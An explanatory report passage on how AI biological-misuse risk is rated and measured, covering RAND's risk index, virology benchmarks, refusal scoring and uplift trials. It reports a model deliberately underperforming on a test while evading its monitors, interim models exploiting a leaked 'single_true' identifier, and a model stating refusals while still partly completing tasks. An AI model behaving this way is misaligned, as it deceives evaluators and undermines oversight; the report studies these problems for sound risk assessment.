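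Before labels are combined, their writers and readers need to agree on what they mean. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gives the standard example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked what odds they meant. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

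That is an anecdote about a handful of people, but experiments point the same way. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed volunteers sentences from climate reports containing terms such as "very likely", which have official numerical definitions, and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50 per cent than the official values, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

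Defining "moderate" in an appendix is therefore not enough, and a developer would do better to write the range beside the word every time. The Index's labels avoid probability words, but their meaning also shifts when other publications report them. Zakaria's "recommended action" appears as "high concern" on RAND's project page and as "high misuse potential" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The original label was advice about what to do next, whereas "high misuse potential" describes the tool.

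### Whether two reviewers would agree

If a second group of reviewers scored the same tools with the same instructions, some labels would change. Percentage agreement is the obvious measure of how many stay the same, but it flatters the reviewers, because people who handed out labels at random would also agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

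A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a second panel labeled the 57 tools in the Index and used each label as often as the original reviewers did.

| Original reviewers | Second panel: red | Second panel: amber | Second panel: unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Amber | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 3 | 25 | 29 |
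| Total | 13 | 15 | 29 | 57 |

The panels agree on 43 tools, or 75 per cent. They would agree on 38 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.754 − 0.380) / 0.620, or about 0.60. If a disagreement between red and unflagged counts four times as much as one between neighbouring bands, the weighted kappa rises to 0.73, because the panels disagreed that widely on only two tools.

The guide most people use to interpret kappa, Landis and Koch (1977), calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary. For a government deciding which tools to examine, the top row of the table is more useful than these labels, because it shows that four of the 13 red tools would have missed the list if the other panel had done the rating.

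Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, for example if they learned from the same manual and share its mistakes. Low agreement is still informative, because when two panels contradict each other about a tool, at least one must be wrong.

Measuring agreement requires reviewers to record their ratings before they confer, which consensus procedures tend to discourage. Marshall and colleagues built a set of 542 test questions in three tiers of risk by putting every question through three rounds of expert review and keeping only those that all the reviewers approved. They acknowledge that placing a question involves subjective judgement about where the threshold lies. Consensus is a good way to produce a clean test set, but the finished set does not show how often the experts disagreed during review.

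Outsiders cannot repeat the Index's ratings because it does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues take the omission to be deliberate, to avoid pointing people to tools they could misuse, and withheld tool names themselves. They had to build a substitute list of protein engineering tools from a public database, and found that the database left out some influential ones. A second panel that RAND trusts with the names could still check the ratings by scoring the same tools privately and publishing only the table of agreement.

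### Deciding what to examine next

Supporters of these instruments can answer much of this criticism well. According to Zakaria, the Index is meant to help prioritise tools for deeper assessment. That doesn't require precise scores, just as a hospital's triage nurse doesn't need to estimate each patient's chance of death precisely. If the red tools get a closer look, ranking them in the wrong order matters little, and a harmless tool mistakenly rated red wastes some of the evaluators' time.

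The reply answers many of the objections about fine ranking. Triage needs roughly what Cox calls weak consistency, which here means that every red tool really is riskier than every unflagged one. The 57 tools form 1,596 pairs, of which 377 match a red tool with an unflagged one. If the Index meets Cox's condition, its labels would reliably order those 377 pairs, or about 24 per cent of the total. That is a poor ranking, but it may be adequate for deciding where to start.

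The Index fails as triage when it leaves a dangerous tool unflagged, and no one currently knows how often that happens. Evaluators could find out by examining some of the unflagged tools as closely as the red ones. They would need to examine quite a few, because even if they picked ten of the 29 at random and found nothing wrong, as many as six of the 29 could still be dangerous. A sample of ten would miss all six about 6 per cent of the time.

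The shortlisting leaves a larger gap, because 1,074 of the 1,131 tools never received the two ratings. If 2 per cent of those deserved a red label, the Index would have missed about 21 such tools, more than it found. The true proportion is probably lower than among the 57 rated tools, since the shortlisting aimed for the most advanced ones, but rating a random sample of the rejected tools would do more to estimate that proportion than any improvement to the scoring rule.

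Rating tools one at a time also leaves out what they can do together. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when a biological tool is connected to a general-purpose AI system that plans and reasons, and that rigid categories miss risks at the boundaries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also pays particular attention to tools that AI agents operate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* places laboratory work by AI agents in its high tier because the risk grows with autonomy, even if each output may be ordinary. An unflagged tool could therefore become worth examining, without itself changing, because someone connected it to a better language model, so a triage list needs a rule for reopening such cases.

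The defence also assumes that people will treat a red label as a reason to examine the tool more closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already presents the result as a finding about misuse potential, and ministers will probably do the same. The assessors cannot control how people read the label, but they could publish what the deeper assessments found. If nine of the 13 red tools turned out to be less worrying than their labels suggested, readers would learn how seriously to take future red labels.

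### The Risk Index Observatory

A survey like this goes out of date quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and descriptive, and is developing the Risk Index Observatory to replace the one-off list with a continuously updated one. The public will see summaries and charts, while governments that RAND trusts will get the detailed assessments. RAND eventually wants to use automated web searches to find new tools in near real time, and a specialised language model to screen them from their technical descriptions before experts review them.

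A language model could help most with the 95 per cent of tools that the Index found but never rated, because it can read a thousand descriptions for little money. But nobody has established how reliable its ratings would be. RAND could measure this by having experts rate a random sample of tools without seeing the model's answers, then comparing the two sets of ratings in the same table as for two human panels. The sample should include tools that the model screened out, since no expert would otherwise see them.

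The Observatory will also include a calculator for developers. A developer will enter a tool's characteristics and release plans and receive a "calibrated self-assessment of risk" with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says that the result will not serve as a safety certificate. The calculator could be useful before release, when the developer can still restrict access. But its results would be calibrated, in either of the senses defined earlier, only if RAND tied each one to a stated level of risk or checked its probabilities against events. Agreement with the Index's ratings would show only that the calculator reproduces the judgement of the people who built it. Developers can also change their answers until the result looks better, so RAND should compare some of their entries with independent ratings of the same tools.

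## Capability tests as an input to the score

The Global Risk Index judged what each tool could do largely from other people's published evidence. Evaluators can instead test a language model with a set of questions, and developers often report the percentage it gets right when they explain a biology rating. That percentage depends heavily on who wrote the questions, how strictly the evaluators marked the answers and which people they compared the model with.

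### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with outside colleagues in 2025. A typical question describes laboratory work that has gone wrong and asks what to do about it. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. After review, editing and trials on non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of which include an image. According to SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the test covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out overtly hazardous material. A high score is therefore evidence of skills closely related to dangerous ones.

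SecureBio recommends a version in which several answers to a question may be correct, and the model earns the mark only if it selects all of them. An easier version asks for a single correct answer. With five options, random guessing would score 20 per cent on the easier version and about 3 per cent on the harder one.

The choice of test version can hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI's report on o3 used the easier version, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent.

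SecureBio had expert virologists take the harder version to obtain a baseline. The virologists averaged about 22 per cent, according to the paper by Götting and colleagues that introduced the test. The table lists that figure alongside later scores, including those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Who took the test | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
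| Expert virologists | about 22% | Harder version |
| o1 | 35% | Harder version |
| o3 | 44% | Harder version |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release, April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio's test, no refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release, 2026) | 57.8% | SecureBio's test, leaving out questions the model refused |
| Grok 4.6 (2026) | 67.4% | xAI's own figure, answer format not given |

The last row may not belong in the same ranking as the others, because 67 per cent on the easier version could be a worse result than 52 per cent on the harder one.

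GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took the test but still got nearly half the questions wrong. All-or-nothing marking keeps everybody's score low, so the experts' 22 per cent does not measure the share of laboratory problems that a virologist can solve. Experts also often answer only a subset of the questions, which can make comparisons with them unreliable. On another SecureBio test, covering rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 also ranked in the "100th percentile", although one expert who answered two questions had outscored it.

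SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0 per cent plus or minus 0.3. A margin this narrow presumably reflects variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of the much larger set of problems that a virologist might meet, chance in the choice of questions adds a margin of about five points either way. The wider margin is the relevant one for risk assessors, because they are concerned with the model's ability across that larger set of problems.

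Models also do well on other biology exams. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Justen, among other work, for the finding that leading models match or outperform experts in several specialised areas.

### Marking written answers by machine

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test instantly, but written instructions for a laboratory procedure are closer to what a user would ask for. Having experts mark these instructions is slow and expensive, so RAND tried using an automated grader, which Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. The team asked 11 language models to write out common laboratory procedures, and the grader scored each answer against a rubric listing what a good answer should contain.

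GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, both long since overtaken, scored highest, and scores rose with general reasoning ability. The grader matched human experts in preliminary checks, but Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study before anyone relies on it. They also found it hard to write rubrics that deal properly with the order of steps. A procedure can contain every correct step and still fail because two are in the wrong order, yet a grader that only checks whether each step is present would give it full marks.

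### Agents that choose and run biological tools

Most of these exams test what a model knows. Lee and colleagues, also at RAND, tested what seven language models could do as agents that can browse the web, run code and work through a task without a person guiding each step.

The RAND study included an exam on choosing the right tool. In 32 direct questions, agents had to identify the software that performs a given function. In 29 scenarios, they were given a design goal that carried some risk and had to work out what kind of tool they needed. They answered each question once with a list of 53 tools to choose from and once without it, and the team ran the whole exam three times. Many models scored at or near 80 per cent on the direct questions, but all seven did worse on the scenarios.

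Some of that drop came from models refusing to answer, but Lee and colleagues saw it even in models that answered nearly everything. They also warn that the drop does not measure the effect of adding a scenario, because the two sets contain different questions and the scenarios may have been harder.

The team then had the agents operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as high priorities. The agents could often run the tools, but most could not do so every time. Many failures came from mishandling data and similar mistakes in working without help. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, which is a little surprising because it suggests that an expert user could not easily fix an agent's failures by explaining the biology. The graders checked whether the agent had followed a sensible workflow, but nobody tested whether the resulting designs would work.

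### Eight steps at 80 per cent

An agent that performs most steps correctly may still rarely finish a task. As in Walsh's five-step scenario, the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances at each necessary step. For eight steps:

P(task) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Anterola and colleagues use the same rule for the phases of a cyberattack. With eight steps and an 80 per cent chance of success at each, the chance of completing all of them is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, it is 43 per cent. The right-hand column below replaces one of the eight steps with hands-on work that the model cannot help with and that the user completes successfully one time in ten.

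| Success at each ordinary step | Eight ordinary steps | Seven ordinary steps and one hands-on step at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 17% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 92% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

However good the model becomes, the hands-on step limits the chance of completing the whole task to 10 per cent. This is the main reason why a model that beats every virologist on a written test might add little to the danger from a novice. But raising the success rate on each of the other seven steps from 80 to 90 per cent more than doubles the chance of completing the task, from 2.1 to 4.8 per cent, and an estimate of added harm depends on that increase as well as on the limit.

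The calculation also assumes that each step is tried only once. Someone who can see that a step has failed and can repeat it is much more likely to succeed. If each try has an 80 per cent chance of success, three independent tries per step raise the chance to 99.2 per cent for each step and 94 per cent for all eight. Ten independent tries at the hands-on step would raise its chance of success from 10 to 65 per cent. In practice the tries are not independent, because a person who lacks the skill will probably fail again for the same reason. Some failures are also noticed only several steps later.

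Taking the probabilities from a benchmark also creates a subtler problem. The formula is exact only if each p is the chance of succeeding at that step *given* success at all the earlier ones, but a benchmark gives only the average success rate for each step separately. Suppose 80 per cent of users succeed at each step. If the same 80 per cent succeed every time, 80 per cent finish the task, but if different people fail at different steps, perhaps nobody does. The figure of 17 per cent assumes, for convenience, that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next.

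A benchmark score, such as Model Q's 90 per cent, is not a person's chance of success at a step, but the methods above still treat it as one. To connect the two, evaluators need trials with human participants or, failing that, expert estimates of the probability that corresponds to a given score. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk, even though SecureBio has good reason to stress the value of its tests.

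### Saturation, recall and leaked answers

A test is saturated when the best models score too close to its practical maximum for their scores to distinguish them. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, is more or less saturated in biology. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports a score of about 87 per cent for o1, against 60 for human experts, and xAI reports 90.9 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 90.0 for Grok 4.6. The drop between xAI's two models is too small to show that the newer one knows less biology.

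WMDP also concentrates on theory, and a model can answer many theoretical questions by recalling what it has read. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid testing recall. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps if the procedure came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. Twelve other experts then took the test. OpenAI set its warning level at 36.4 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Because only twelve experts took the test, two or three of them largely determined that level. Astra scored 48.4 per cent, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test because it may be close to saturation. Retiring a test can make sense even when the score is below half, because the highest achievable score is lower than 100 per cent if some questions are ambiguous, and a score well above the warning level no longer affects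 the decision.

Developers replace saturated tests with harder ones, which interrupts the series of comparable scores over time. A newer model also may not outscore an older one on every test. Astra set a record on VCT, but it scored 61.6 per cent on SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, against 67.6 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor who wants a single capability number has to decide which result counts for more.

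Published questions can end up in training data, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Evaluators therefore keep many tests private, and RAND has not released its tool-selection questions. Private tests can still reveal information about their answers. In one OpenAI test, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one was correct, but some interim versions inferred this from an identifier in the test environment that included the words "single_true".

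That test had a further weakness. Astra scored 0.0 per cent on it, though a model naming one candidate at random each time would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. The zero probably reflects how many candidates Astra named more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has retired the test.

### Refusals and deliberate failure

Models refuse many biology questions because developers train them to, and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. Evaluators correct for this by scoring only the questions the model answered, which assumes that the refused questions were as hard for the model as the others. On TroubleshootingBench the correction raises Astra's score from 48.4 to 63.5 per cent, which implies that it refused about 24 per cent of the questions, or 37 of the 156. Without that assumption, its true ability could lie anywhere from 48 per cent, if it would have got every refused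 question wrong, to 72 per cent, if it would have got them all right.

When a model refuses most of a test, its score depends almost entirely on what is assumed about the questions it refused. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about selected human pathogens, but only on the questions Claude Opus 4 answered, which were fewer than one in ten.

A model may state a refusal and still help with the task. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it, framed as a safer alternative. On one task, the model stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. Counting refusal statements would therefore overrate the safeguards, and discarding those runs would also underrate the model's ability.

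A better remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI does this for the most worrying biological capabilities. Usually only the developer can provide such a version, so outsiders depend on its cooperation. The helpful-only version is not always stronger. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and another version scored 0.40. OpenAI sensibly reports the higher figure.

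A capable model might also answer badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on a test without its monitors noticing. Because the researchers set out to produce this behavior, the finding does not show that Astra held back on the biology tests. However, it does mean that evaluators can no longer rule this out by reading the model's written reasoning, where until recently they could reasonably expect to see signs of deliberate failure. Errors of this kind make the score too low, so a low score deserves more suspicion than a high one.

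### Why biological tools are harder to test

Biological tools take different inputs and produce different outputs, so evaluators often cannot use a test designed for one tool on another. Evaluators also lack verified answers for the cases that matter most, because checking a dangerous prediction in the laboratory could itself be dangerous.

Instead of dangerous tasks, assessors use proxy tasks, which are harmless problems that seem to call for the same skill. In one of OpenAI's proxies, a language model equipped with software studies 5,000 variants of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, each labelled with how well it assembled in the laboratory. The model then ranks 1,100 variants whose results it has not seen. The score is the correlation between its ranking and the true one, where 1 would be perfect. A simple method based on a freely available protein model gets 0.288, Astra got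 0.528, and OpenAI's provisional warning level is 0.600.

Three newer proxies also use unpublished laboratory results, so a model cannot have read the answers. Astra did not reach the warning level on any of them, but OpenAI admits that it found those levels difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 experts. It defends the tests by arguing that a model that fails a constrained prediction task is unlikely to manage open-ended design, which is harder. That is plausible, but a model could also pass every proxy and still be unable to design anything dangerous. Proxies of this kind are therefore better at ruling a capability out than at showing that it exists, provided that they test the skills that open-ended design requires.

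To save laboratory work, OpenAI tried using AI models to check another model's designs. The model being tested designed stretches of DNA, and other models predicted how well proteins would bind to them. Astra beat a freely available design method 11 per cent of the time, far below the warning level of 90 per cent. OpenAI dropped the task because a better score might only mean that the model had learned to reproduce the predicting models' errors.

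The remaining source is developers' claims about their tools in papers. Evaluators can sometimes check these claims by rebuilding the tool and testing whether it performs as described. AI agents have become good at this rebuilding. On a SecureBio test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance, against 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. This ability should make published claims easier to verify, and it weakens the case for giving a tool a low availability score only because its developer has not released it.

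### What developers leave out of their reports

Readers can only allow for these problems if a developer describes its tests properly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They include reporting the number of questions, the marking method, the model version and the human baseline. STREAM rates only the description of a test, so a developer could score well by reporting a poor benchmark thoroughly.

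Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed at the time and covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met for at least one test, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met in any report. The best-reported test met 11 criteria at least in part, and no test in the Gemini report met more than five.

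None of the three gave a sample question, fully described how the evaluators prompted and equipped the model, or stated what result would have changed the conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a risk rating. If a developer concludes that a model falls below a threshold without saying what score would have put it above, readers cannot tell whether the test influenced the rating.

The Gemini report compared the model only with Google's earlier ones, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They note that the comparison is imperfect because the model's VCT score comes from the easier version of the test and the experts' score from the harder one.

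The review covers three reports that came out before the standard existed, and suggests that reporting has become more detailed over time. OpenAI's account of TroubleshootingBench supports this, as it describes the question writers, the twelve experts and the warning level. xAI's report on Grok 4.6 is an exception, because it gives the VCT result only as a percentage, without the answer format, an expert score or a margin of error. It concludes that the model offers "limited actionable uplift" to someone already trained. The same report shows Grok's score falling from 87.0 to 79.6 per cent on one test of laboratory procedures and rising from 71.1 to 80.7 per cent on another. Without margins of error, a reader cannot tell whether either change is real.

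## Uplift trials

An uplift trial tests a model together with the people who have to understand its answers and act on them, whereas a benchmark tests the model alone. Researchers recruit people who lack training in a task, give some of them an AI model, and compare how the two groups do. A good trial comes closer to measuring uplift than any other evidence used in a biological risk score. But trials are slow and expensive, and most of those published so far were too small to support firm conclusions.

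### How a trial works

Most uplift trials use the same design as drug trials. The researchers decide who counts as a novice, recruit people who fit, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the treatment group can also use one or more AI models. Everyone gets the same task. Then instruments measure the results, or experts grade them without knowing which group produced them.

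People who choose to use a chatbot may differ from people who don't, for instance by being better with computers. Random assignment removes that choice, so such differences tend to even out as the groups get larger. Blind grading guards against bias from expert graders who expect AI to be dangerous or useless. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), facilitators checked every written plan and deleted remarks such as "the LLM told me" before the graders saw it.

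Researchers should also fix the main outcome and the statistical test before they see the results, and preferably register both publicly. If a model has no effect, a trial that tests twenty outcomes at the 5 per cent level will still produce one "significant" result on average, and researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can choose that one.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Researchers measure uplift by comparing the success rate in the control group, p₀, with the success rate in the group with the model, p₁. They express it either as a difference, p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, or as a ratio, p₁ / p₀. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders.

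| | Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| Model S | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |

Model R looks worse by the ratio, but Model S looks worse by the difference. If a thousand people attempt each task, Model R adds 20 successes and Model S adds 200. The difference is therefore more useful for estimating how much harm a model adds, provided that the trial's task is about as hard as the real one.

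Success rates in a trial usually differ from those in a real attack, because researchers choose how difficult the task is and a real attacker would face a longer and harder one. An assessor who thinks the real success rate without AI is 0.1 per cent can multiply it by Model R's ratio of three to get 0.3 per cent with AI. Adding Model R's increase of two percentage points would instead give 2.1 per cent, seven times as much. Multiplying seems more sensible here, but it assumes that the ratio stays the same as the task gets harder, and there are hardly any data on that.

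A ratio also has an upper limit. If the control group succeeds half the time, no model can score above 2. As people get better at finding help online, the highest possible ratio falls.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. It is close to the ordinary ratio for rare outcomes but larger for common ones. For Model S it is 2.67. The two ratios are easy to confuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Multiplying 5 per cent by 4.16 would overstate the accuracy with models, at about 21 per cent.

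### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power and call a result significant if a gap at least as large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. With p̄ as the average of the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

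The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. To detect a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, the numerator is (0.793 + 0.339)², or 1.281, and the denominator is 0.06², or 0.0036, which gives 356 people per group, or 712 in all. Detecting Model S's effect would take only 82 people per group, while detecting Model R's would take about 770, even though Model R's ratio is higher.

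Rare successes are thus expensive to study, and novices rarely succeed at realistic tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a trial cannot reveal a model's value if most people succeed without it. This works if the model helps a lot, but if it raises success only from 1 to 3 per cent, almost everyone in both groups will fail.

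RAND published a working paper in 2025 on randomised trials of people using AI. Gupta and colleagues cite it on the difficulty of recruiting participants, making the setting realistic and getting enough statistical power. Spending more on one of these leaves less for the others, and a realistic laboratory study costs far more per person than a desk-based one.

### Trials of written plans

Participants in the first trials were asked to write plans. Writing a plan is safe and fairly cheap, and a plan can cover stages that researchers could not ethically let anyone carry out.

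In RAND's 2024 study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had red teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some also with a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues count 15 teams, assigned at random, and report no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 64 per cent of the time. A trial with 15 teams split evenly has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about one and a half standard deviations or more, large enough for a typical team with a model to beat about 93 per cent of the teams without one. The study could therefore have ruled out a very large improvement in planning, but not a moderate one.

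OpenAI's early-warning study was larger, with 50 experts and 50 students, and produced the scores that Walsh converted into probabilities. Gupta and colleagues summarise its result as at most mild uplift from GPT-4, which was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons each needs a p-value below 0.005.

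That correction reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. It suits a drug company that wants to claim a benefit, because the company should need strong evidence for the claim. When a developer wants to claim that a model poses no danger, missing a real effect is the worse mistake. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the uncorrected pattern as possible mild uplift and for admitting how hard it is to calibrate a threshold from such results. Even a highly statistically significant gain of one mark out of ten would not solve that problem, because nobody knows how much more dangerous a person becomes when their plan earns one more mark.

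Anthropic's uplift trials have used small samples. A 2024 trial with 30 experts in three groups showed no significant uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues. In a 2025 trial with eight to ten people in each condition, Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, without a significance test. If scores had a maximum, as is usual, the control group must have averaged below 40 per cent of it, because 2.53 times 40 per cent is more than 100 per cent.

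A ratio from so few people is imprecise. For example, if two groups of nine people had average scores of 30 and 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the ratio would be 2.53, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.6 to 4.0. That range would include Sonnet 4's figure of 1.70. Anthropic's result is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but the trial was too small to measure the ratio to two decimal places.

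### The Threshold Exceedance Criteria

Before collecting any data, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to decide how much uplift is too much, which neither a p-value nor a ratio can determine. Their Threshold Exceedance Criteria define who may take part, what kind of attack the plans must cover, and what counts as material uplift. They then applied the criteria to a pre-release model in a trial with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

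Biology participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and could have at most an unfinished degree in the field. One group planned with the internet alone, and another used the model from the start. Comparing these groups measures what the team calls generative uplift, the model's help in creating a plan. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on a second day, which measures revisionist uplift. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan. The operational experts had backgrounds in terrorism, organised crime or security work.

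A gain in score counts as material uplift only if, in both comparisons, it is statistically significant after correction and at least 10 per cent of the scale's range. The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Biology raised the least concern of the four domains. The developers then trained the model further and strengthened its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

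Fixing the rule in advance is an improvement, because a developer cannot change it after seeing the score, but the rule itself is debatable. On a scale of 0 to 100 per cent, a gain has to reach ten percentage points, so a model that tripled the estimated chance of success from 4 to 12 per cent would not meet the threshold on that measure. The technical experts put the average chance that a model-assisted biological plan would lead to the release of a weapon at 7 per cent, and at probabilities that low, a rule based on percentage points will miss large relative increases.

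The revisionist comparison has a different weakness. People who returned for the second day had four more hours as well as the model, and nobody returned without the model, so some of any improvement may be due to the extra time. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, and since the rule requires both, extra time alone could not have produced a finding of material uplift.

The graders disagreed so much that the way of combining them mattered. The team also set a test of reliability, which concerns how likely the plans are to work at all. From a database of 89 past biological plots, it took a threshold of 26 per cent for using a weapon, because 23 plots got that far, and 4 per cent for causing mass casualties. (None of the 89 caused 100 casualties, so the team used the four that caused ten or more as an upper bound.)

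| Average estimate for model-assisted biological plans | Technical experts | Operational experts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a weapon | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |

The rule takes the lower of the two estimates, so biology fell below both thresholds. If the team had averaged them, the figure for mass casualties would have been 11 per cent, well above the 4 per cent threshold. An attack has to succeed both technically and operationally, which is a reason to take the lower estimate. But both panels rated the whole plan, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than seven, which suggests that at least one panel was guessing badly.

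The graders had to rate each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded. This instruction is worth copying because it gives the conditional probabilities needed to multiply stages together. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the ratings are still opinions about plans that nobody carried out.

### Trials on a computer

Scale AI's research division ran the computer-based study, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Its tasks had right answers, so scoring did not rely on opinions about a plan. On nearly every set of questions, novices who used models did far better than those who did not. In one coding task from ABC-Bench, the average score rose from 0.167 without a model to 0.778 with one.

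The exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which the control group averaged 0.582 and the group with models averaged 0.534, a statistically negligible difference. The control group's fairly high score left less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the result, since 0.582 was still well below the maximum. Long tasks may also give novices more chances to follow a wrong suggestion.

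Novices with access to models scored 28 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, while experts without models averaged 22 per cent. However, o3, one of the models the novices could use, had scored 44 per cent by itself in SecureBio's testing, so many of the novices would apparently have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged. A model's benchmark score can thus overstate what a novice achieves with it, even when the novice's task is to answer the same benchmark.

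### Trials in the laboratory

Plans and quizzes don't measure manual skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it.

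If the model had made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would still have occurred about 26 per cent of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2025 that found no evidence of uplift, but with only eight participants it was very unlikely to find any.

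The Los Alamos team argues that uplift studies should drop significance tests and focus on describing how people use AI. Its best evidence comes from an earlier version of the study, in which a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error, which points to a specific weakness that a later model might not have. But anyone building a risk estimate eventually needs a number, and a detailed description of five people cannot provide one. A large enough trial can serve both aims, and the next one was meant to be that large.

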